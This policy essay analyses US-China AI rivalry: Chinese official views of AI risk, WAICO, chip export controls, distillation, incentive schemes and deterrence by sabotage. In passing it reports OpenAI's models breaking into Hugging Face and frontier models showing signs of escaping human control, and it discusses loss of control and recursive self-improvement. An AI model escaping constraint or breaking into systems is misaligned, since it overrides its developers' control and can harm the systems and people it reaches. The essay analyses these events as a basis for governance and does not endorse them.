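The best guide to official policy is President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". But none of his four recommendations was to slow down. He also called AI a new engine of economic growth and compared it to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

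Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI's risks in September. He worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could disrupt society, and next that cyberattacks could make sensitive data easier to steal. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. A security minister would naturally put domestic order first, so the essay is better evidence of his own priorities than of the leadership's view of the long-term risk.

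*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published stronger language on 16 November. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it is unlikely to have been an editor's oversight.

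*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the language on existential risk in a *Qiushi* article the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the article as the journal's own opinion, and some translate its key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The article shows that a Party writer can now discuss the danger openly, but it does not commit the government to anything.

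Qing's remedies are also milder than the warning. They include better tools for finding risks, safety limits that nobody may cross, and room for industry to experiment. Because rivals distrust one another, Qing would begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These projects could help officials get to know one another, but they would reveal little about whether anyone was secretly training a dangerous model.

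In July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website treated loss of control as a real risk after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), still insisted that the answer was better governance and never a refusal to develop AI. Zhong blamed the American preference for letting the market lead, but also criticised the EU for holding back innovation with overly strict regulation.

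Mutual restraint requires governments to believe that racing makes AI much more dangerous, so that d is well above d′. A government that thinks AI is equally dangerous at any speed will see no safety benefit in slowing down, however frightened it is. Qing and Zhong both write about danger, but they attribute it mainly to weak governance and misuse. A coalition that wants China to hold back still has to persuade it that racing adds to the danger.

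Chinese state media have published concerns about superintelligence before. In January the *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a discussion of why the world worries about superintelligence. An interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, headlined "Better slow than sorry", distinguished AGI, a useful tool, from superintelligence, which might be malevolent and hard to control. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

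The danger may seem remote to China because its models trail the leading ones. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were discussing, and thought Chinese developers might need to speed up. If he is right, Chinese estimates of the danger will rise as Chinese models improve, perhaps too late for an agreement to do much good. Detailed reports of American incidents might raise those estimates sooner. The Hugging Face break-in prompted a serious discussion on a Party website within days, whereas American essays about slowing down mostly provoked suspicion.

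### How China reads American calls for restraint

China's official position on those essays is hostile. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that in September, after Amodei called on developers to pace frontier AI development, the Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. In the same essay, Amodei had said that the United States should slow China's progress, including through chip controls, and that global pacing would need China's cooperation. Chinese officials could easily see this as a request to fall further behind and then agree to stay there.

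In state media, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) went further and presented the calls as an attempt to maintain market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers. Established companies can pay for audits and extra tests more easily than newcomers. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic had signed large contracts for computing power, including more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon.

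Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai had made similar criticisms in June. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the Anthropic Institute called for a pause three days after the company filed confidentially for its share sale. It added that eight American technology companies had agreed in May to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, where outsiders would find a pause especially hard to check. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) objected that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. China's military would certainly notice that such a ban leaves the weapons available for use against China.

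The commercial argument is plausible but does not show that the companies are insincere, since a company can fear its own technology and also want rules that suit it. For a rival government, their sincerity matters less than what they give up. When *Global Times* published its criticism, the companies had given up very little. Anthropic has since postponed a training run by at least six weeks, which is better evidence than an essay but still a small sacrifice. A law that bound every American developer would be far more persuasive, because a company's board could not reverse it when profits fell.

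The US government has done little to make American restraint look likely. Before meeting Xi in September, President Trump said that regulating AI could let China overtake America, and he has repeatedly said that the leading nation "wins". A Chinese official who believed him would put the chance of American restraint well below 70%. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", which may raise that estimate if the two governments specify what the guardrails are.

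Distrust also exists among the people who build Chinese models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over the work he spent years mastering. Liu says slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies would build the same systems anyway. He therefore has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply. Liu is only one researcher, but mutual racing is stable in the example for the same reason he gives.

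Some people are more open to cooperation on AI. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing defence conference in September that there was "a growing need" for it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought the two presidents could help without a formal agreement, just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. That would give officials on each side permission to discuss the subject, which is probably more useful at this stage than another statement of principles.

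### Exclusive blocs and the organisation in Shanghai

China officially opposes groups of the kind that Amodei and the US State Department want. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* reports that after ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, the Foreign Ministry repeated that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. The newspaper itself argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow development. It also wrote that China would not surrender control of critical technologies to others, which suggests that a coalition may not obtain restraint through restrictions alone.

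China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, discusses it in connection with the ambition to set global AI norms. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos.

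Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The ministry said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

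WAICO's functions do not include testing frontier models, limiting training or inspecting data centres. China is also the only member that builds frontier AI, so any such limit would fall on China alone unless the United States joined or accepted a parallel one. We can therefore learn little from WAICO about whether China would hold back. It is clearer from WAICO that China wants to use AI diplomacy to gain influence over standards and the goodwill of developing countries.

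It has a good chance of getting both. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting, while most other groups chose safety. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, and 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Such help is more useful to a health or farming ministry with no AI industry to regulate than talks about loss of control. A coalition that offers these countries only safety rules will struggle to compete.

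### What Chinese law already allows

The Chinese government has plenty of experience controlling its AI companies. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within political limits. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content.

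These rules deal mainly with content and public order, and the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. They would therefore not cover an internal model that was improving its own successor. But a state that can keep a chatbot off the market because of a political answer could also order a company to stop a training run. Whether China would keep an agreement depends much more on what its leaders want than on their legal powers.

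Foreigners would still find it hard to confirm that the government had issued the order and that the company had obeyed. Strong control over companies makes it easier for a government both to comply and to hide a violation.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

For years, several AI experts insisted that the Chinese government and laboratories did not take AGI seriously as a goal. Much of the official evidence still supports a version of that view. China's five-year plan promotes "AI Plus", the use of AI throughout industry and public services. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), a 2026 article in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, describes AI as a tool of production and rejects the idea that it is an independent mind. In its view, China's advantages are plentiful electricity, a complete industrial base and millions of factories where AI can be tried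 out.

The introduction to an English translation of Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts this practical approach with an American "messianic pursuit of superintelligence", but adds that Xi's belief in AI as a cure for the country's problems is no less messianic. The Council on Foreign Relations also considers China's strategy somewhat different, "by choice or by necessity", and calls the Chinese argument against relying on large language models self-serving. Necessity seems to explain much of the strategy. The *Hongqi Wengao* contributor names advanced training chips as a main bottleneck and wants China to move from following to leading, so China might drop its current emphasis on practical uses if it had many more chips.

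Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba announced superintelligence as a goal in 2025, although Sheehan pointed out in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". More recent statements are harder to dismiss as marketing. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". However, jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

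These views conflict less than they appear to, because one is mostly about the government and the other about companies. The government wants to lead in AI, but there is little public evidence that it has organised the country around building superintelligence. Several companies, however, are trying to automate AI research, which might lead them to superintelligence even if the government never decides to race for it.

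Some developments would be strong evidence of a government decision to race:

- The state takes scarce chips from many companies and gives them to one or two.
- Developers stop publishing the weights of their best models.
- Leading researchers disappear from conferences and public company roles.
- Military or security agencies take over the most advanced training runs.

Chinese developers publish many of their model weights, and *Global Times* boasts that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. A government seeking sole possession of a decisive weapon would be unlikely to encourage that. But open weights do make restraint harder, because neither Beijing nor anyone else can recall them.

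If the Chinese leadership mainly wants economic growth, it should find a limit on superintelligence fairly easy to accept, provided that factories and hospitals can keep using AI. The coalition could easily undermine this by emphasizing how much power superintelligence would bring. Amodei's picture of medieval swordsmen facing Marines, for example, gives Chinese leaders an excellent reason to catch up. Warning about loss of control is safer than predicting dominance, but it is hard to give a convincing warning without implying that dominance is possible, because an AI powerful enough to escape everyone's control would also be a tempting weapon.

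### Russia and the Gulf states

Russia has no developer near the frontier and too little compute to win a race alone, so it would give up almost nothing by promising not to train superintelligence. Its cooperation matters because it could steal model weights, shelter people who had stolen them, or use its veto to obstruct action at the UN. Because its relations with most of the coalition are bad, it might value a rival's setback more than its own safety. China, as the leading state in WAICO, is probably better placed to influence Russia than any democracy is.

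The Gulf states have money and electricity, and mainly want access to AI and a share of the business. They have not all chosen the same side. Oman is a founding member of WAICO (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*), while Qatar and the UAE have signed both Pax Silica declarations. In July the United States relaxed its chip restrictions for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

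These governments depend on foreign chips and models, so suppliers could require restraint as a condition of sale. But American and Chinese suppliers might compete by demanding less restraint, and the relaxation for the UAE suggests that military favours can matter more than AI safety. A company could then use a data centre in Abu Dhabi for training that its own government forbids.

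## Choosing offers, denials and threats

A coalition that wants China to hold back on AI can make racing harder, make restraint more rewarding, or threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. The United States has mostly tried to make racing harder, by restricting exports. It has tightened and loosened the restrictions several times since 2022, and did not ask China to limit its AI in return for any of the changes described below.

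### Chips, machines and rented computers

Export controls can work because the supply of advanced AI chips depends on so few companies, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on equipment in 2023. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly. The equipment controls probably matter most in the long run, because a factory can use one machine to make chips for many years.

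Policy on the chips themselves has been less steady. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of a chip to China at half of those to American customers and required buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely. These conditions did not limit which models a buyer could train. If Washington wanted Chinese restraint, it missed a chance to ask for it.

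Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", with linked data centres counted as one. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

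An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the level above which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk. That is enough for research and modest services, but a Chinese company could not train a frontier model at such a site in a reasonable time.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Although Singapore helped found Pax Silica, Singaporean companies now find it harder to get chips in their own country than their American competitors do.

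Enforcement will matter a great deal. Before the rule, the think tank IFP forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. That price is a sign of scarcity, but it also shows that a buyer with enough money could still find a rack.

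The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects that Chinese developers may move training home and use foreign data centres to run finished models. That would be bad for a coalition that wants to know what China is training, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can log what its customers do and cut them off, while nobody outside China can do either at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

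### How far behind China is

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, said in July that its Kimi K3 model trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These comparisons cover released models, so they could miss a larger gap between unreleased ones.

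Amodei considers export controls a major contributor to the American lead, and some testimony from China supports this view. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. Graylin, an expert interviewed by DW, said the controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". Both effects are plausible, and we cannot tell from the lag alone which is larger.

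According to Epoch AI's October figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold each year. If compute were all that mattered, China would be roughly 15 to 17 months behind. The measured gap is less than half that, so Chinese developers seem to make up much of their disadvantage in other ways. They may have better algorithms for their purposes, concentrate their chips on fewer projects, or learn from American models.

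### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's output. A developer sends a huge number of questions to a strong model through an ordinary paid service, then trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing the strong model's weights. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the developer avoids much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers, so distillation can partly replace the compute that export controls deny it.

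The practice became a diplomatic dispute in July, when the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports the allegation that Moonshot ran an internal platform for distillation and switched access methods to avoid detection. According to CTech, Moonshot instead credited changes to its model's architecture. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. The short interval is a weak defence because a developer can use distillation late in training and finish within weeks.

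Whatever Moonshot did, Chinese interest in distillation is well documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that some of the published research is about avoiding detection, and that people with ties to the military or the defence industry did much of that work.

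The US response tries to distinguish copying models from releasing them openly. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defends models with published weights while accusing Chinese companies of theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. But broad sanctions would hurt some American developers, who now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, 2026). The Chinese ministry made effective use of this dependence, noting that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off their access.

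AI companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, limiting each customer's queries, and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures also make the service worse for honest customers. How strict they should be depends on what the coalition wants its lead for. Distillation helps a follower stay close but does not, on its own, put it ahead. For example, the Soviet Union decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and its industry then spent years following IBM's designs. A coalition could tolerate some copying if it only wants to stay ahead, but it has more reason to worry if it wants a lead long enough to pause safely, because copying shortens how long it can pause.

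### Does denial buy time?

Controls protect democracies' lead in AI, but that lead makes AI safer only if they use it to be careful. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which is short even compared with a seven-month lead.

Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips, since Chinese chipmakers no longer have to compete with Nvidia for customers. They are partly right, but the controls are not the only reason. After Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing evidently wants independence even when it can buy American chips, so selling it more of them would slow the effort but not end it.

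The choice depends mainly on when recursive self-improvement begins. US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, less than half the number in a one-gigawatt data centre, and each was less capable than Nvidia's best. If recursive self-improvement begins in the next few years, China will probably still be short of chips. If it doesn't begin until the late 2030s, China's chip industry may need nothing from the coalition and be able to supply every country the coalition has shut out.

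Controls also invite retaliation. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chipmaking, and about 80% of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. As part of the truce, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. So each side has learned that the other will trade away its controls under pressure. That makes controls useful in bargaining but also gives both governments a reason to impose new ones before each round of talks.

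The equipment controls seem well worth keeping, because China will struggle longest to replace the machines and the controls do little harm to ordinary AI users. The controls on chips and rented computers are more useful as something to relax in exchange for limits. They will lose value as Chinese chips improve, so a coalition that plans to trade them should not wait too long.

### What allied denial needs

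The United States and its allies have maintained a joint embargo before. They set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods and enforced them under their own laws. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. CoCom eventually had 17 members, including Japan and Australia.

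CoCom lasted 45 years because its members mostly agreed about the threat, and because the United States paid for much of their defence. American law also threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, members quarrelled whenever an embargo cost them more than it cost Washington. CoCom had stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the stricter rules for the sake of trade and others followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told the companies to supply it anyway, and he lifted the sanctions within months.

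One company could do a lot of damage by selling a few advanced machines. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers, and Western governments did not uncover the sale until years later. Lithography machines pose the same problem, because a few diverted ones could do more lasting harm than thousands of smuggled chips.

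An AI version would need a short list that members write together, customs services that share intelligence, and compensation for the companies that lose most. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, so the Dutch are being asked to give up a far larger share of their trade than most members. Washington wrote the November rule alone, and it could apply import restrictions to countries that tolerate evasion. That may work against Malaysia or Thailand, but it will be less effective against the Netherlands, whose cooperation the coalition cannot replace.

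### Offers to states that comply

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes tying denial to conditions that other countries could meet. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use their control of the chip supply to stop other countries from undercutting the rules. A state that accepted the rules could get the benefits. O'Keefe took the name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear assistance. That programme also shows how an offer can backfire. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

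MacAskill's Forethought note describes a similar bargain in more detail. A state outside his joint project is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. A state in good standing receives model access, trade rights, dividends and a pledge to respect its sovereignty. Members refuse all AI-related trade with any state that is not in good standing.

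The bargain could attract Nigeria or Chile, which have no frontier training to give up. It would probably not be enough for China. If annual profit were a trillion dollars, as assumed earlier, China's free equity would bring it about $12 billion a year, or less than $9 per person. The draft also gives only full members the right to buy H100s or better chips. China would therefore give up independent frontier training and still be unable to buy the chips it wants for its factories and hospitals. Extending that right, under monitoring, to states in good standing would improve the offer more than another percentage point of equity would.

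It is hard to know how far China could rely on the promise about sovereignty. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain signed security assurances in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. If the project creates superintelligence, China would be relying on the goodwill of states it could no longer deter. The promise would be more credible if China kept some means of hurting anyone who broke it, such as a secure nuclear force, and if the coalition promised not to develop AI to defeat that force.

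### Aid and trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, successfully combined rewards and penalties. Its parties agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosols, to stop trading them with non-members, and to restrict imports of products containing them. A non-member could keep trading if the parties found that it met the limits and had reported its data. This is very close to MacAskill's idea of good standing.

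Poor countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help poor countries pay for compliance, with $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, so recipients had a say in how it was run. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty.

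The comparison with CFCs has limits. Companies had substitutes for CFCs, and militaries did not see the chemicals as a way to win wars. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air, but they can't detect secret AI training that way. Those measurements helped when some producers cheated. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China.

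Two features of the CFC limits would still transfer well. The rich countries that had used the most CFCs had to cut first, which made their demands on others easier to accept. The penalties applied to any country that stayed outside the limits, whatever its alliances or system of government. A coalition could copy both features by binding American developers before asking China for anything, and by publishing the conditions under which any country could buy chips.

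### Would a great power depend on its rival's AI?

Under most offers so far, China would rely on models or chips that a rival could withdraw. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 made this risk obvious even to America's allies. According to Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026), Beijing is more focused on strengthening its long-term position than on breakthroughs with Trump, so it is unlikely to give up independence for access to a rival's models or chips.

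Great powers have accepted dependence on a rival when the rival also depended on them and they could manage without the arrangement. From 1993 to 2013, Russia turned uranium from about 20,000 dismantled warheads into fuel for American power stations. At times, this fuel generated about a tenth of US electricity. Russia needed the money, and the United States could have bought fuel elsewhere at a higher price. American astronauts also relied on Russian rockets to reach the International Space Station from 2011 to 2020. Neither arrangement required either country to give up its ability to defend itself.

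A benefit that the coalition can withdraw gives it leverage but also gives China a reason to refuse. Publishing model weights removes that reason but leaves the coalition with nothing to withhold. A mixture might work, in which China gets permanent copies of models that are a year or two old and safe to share, keeps its own companies for everyday AI, and rents additional compute on terms that neither side can change without notice. If China then broke the agreement, it would lose the rented compute, but its hospitals would keep working.

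### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to restrain a rival. They argue that no great power would let another build AI that could dominate it, and that any state that tried should expect others to sabotage its work. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or their power stations.

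They think this standoff already exists, because data centres and AI companies are so vulnerable. They therefore argue that governments should make it safer by explaining how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. If the threat worked, no one would have to carry it out, and states could advance at a similar pace.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise. Under MAIM, it would have to strike before its rival succeeded, on evidence that might be wrong. This is more like bombing another country's nuclear programme, as Israel did when it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then pursued a larger and more secret programme. Nuclear deterrence also becomes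 more stable when each side protects its missiles, whereas MAIM requires each side to leave its data centres exposed.

Suppose a government suspects that a rival is close to decisive superiority. Let q be the chance that the suspicion is right, s the chance that an attack would stop the project, L the loss if the project succeeded, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

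q × s × L > C

The table uses invented numbers, with C fixed at 20.

| Situation | q | s | L | q × s × L | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data centres, even odds | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| The rival disperses and hardens them | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | No |
| The government fears total domination | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 30 | Yes |

The second row shows why the threat may not last, since a rival can bury its computers, spread them out or keep copies of the weights elsewhere. The last row is more worrying, because the government would attack despite a 90% chance that its suspicion was wrong. A government needs less evidence before striking as the belief that superintelligence would decide everything grows stronger.

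Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make related objections in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). States can see a missile launch much more easily than progress inside a laboratory, and AI advances gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to draw a red line. A threat of sabotage is hard to believe if the line is set too early, but if the line is set too late, a sudden run of algorithmic improvements could carry the project past it before anyone acts.

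Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that large AI projects leak too much to stay hidden, that a red line can be useful without being exact, and that recursive self-improvement is a natural place to put one. The argument about leaks is reasonable while thousands of people work at these companies and many use ordinary phones, but it weakens as AI takes over the research. Vague red lines have deterred wars, but they have also caused dangerous misunderstandings. AI companies already let models do much of their programming, so a Chinese official could think the Americans had crossed the line last year.

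A 2026 variant would have France, Britain and the EU take the lead. They would warn every country, including allies, that AI capable of automating AI research would threaten their own survival if it were built outside a cooperative framework. They would respond first with market restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and as a last resort with missile strikes on data centres. At the same time, they would offer an international organisation as an alternative. It would control most frontier compute, and its members could shut down dangerous projects by a minority vote of perhaps 30%.

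The plan's author is unsure whether it would do more good than harm, and the doubt seems justified. A warning directed at everyone is less insulting than one aimed only at China, and it would give Europe a say it now lacks. But Europe relies on American intelligence, weapons and protection, and the US government would at first dismiss a threat to bomb Texas as absurd and later find it unforgivable. The plan cites Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, which did not bring nuclear retaliation, but Ukraine was already at war and had much less to lose. The useful part of the plan is its market restrictions, which Europe could threaten without risking a war and lift once a developer accepted inspection.

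### Combinations that help and harm

| Combination | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, with licences for buyers who accept limits | Reinforcing. The controls make the licence worth having |
| Aid for complying states, with trade limits on others | Reinforcing, as in the Montreal Protocol, if outsiders can qualify |
| Access to models, with strict measures against distillation | Partly cancelling. A customer who can use a model freely can also copy from it |
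| Chip controls, with deterrence by sabotage | Cancelling. A state that cannot catch up has more reason to sabotage the leader |
| Strong protection of data centres, with deterrence by sabotage | Cancelling. Protection against thieves also protects a bid for dominance |
| Pledges to respect sovereignty, with threats to bomb data centres | Cancelling, unless both sides have agreed exactly what would justify an attack |

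The order of offers, denials and threats also matters. The United States announced its November restrictions two days before President Trump landed in Shenzhen, and they took effect on the day he and Xi held their talks. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext. The commerce ministry said the restrictions violated what the two presidents had agreed.

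The talks went ahead anyway. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Five days later Beijing extended its pause on mineral restrictions. So tighter denial does not automatically wreck diplomacy. But Xi had his own reasons for calm, including a Party congress in 2027, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China kept a "re-escalation switch". Agreeing to keep talking also requires much less trust than stopping a training run in return for the other side's promise to stop its own.

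The November rule could still become part of an offer. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and Washington could grant these to operators that log large training runs and keep each run below an agreed limit. Chinese companies would get compute they badly want, and the coalition could monitor work that might otherwise move out of its sight. The United States would need to apply the same limit to its own developers, or Chinese officials would reasonably call the licence another way of keeping China behind. It should also promise not to tighten the terms while a customer complies, because a company that expects to lose access anyway has little reason to accept the limit.

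## Deciding what to ask for and how to check it

Besides working out what it can offer China, a coalition has to decide what to ask for. Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement with authoritarian governments. Huamani and Chan summarise them, from most to least feasible, as a ban on certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and "full pacing" or a pause.

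That order reflects how hard it would be to get governments to sign, not how hard it would be to check that they complied. A government could easily prove that it had switched off a data centre but could hardly prove that it had never used AI to design a germ.

### Four requests

| Request | What a state gives up | What cheating would gain | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Little that it admits to wanting | A secret weapon, perhaps one it could develop without AI | How public models respond; for secret state use, the state's own queries |
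| Testing before release | Weeks of sales and some trade secrets | A short commercial lead | Test results, and proof that the released model is the tested one |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The fastest possible progress | A lead that compounds | Which models do AI research, and with how much compute |
| Full pacing or a pause | Some economic growth and military advantage | Possibly a decisive lead | Every large stock of chips and what it is doing |

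**The ban** would forbid states from using AI to produce biological weapons or letting users do so. Outsiders could check public models without inspectors by buying access and testing whether the models refuse. A serious ban would restrict China more than it first appears, because users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, so the ban would limit which weights Chinese developers could publish. Checking what a government laboratory asks its own AI would require reading the queries.

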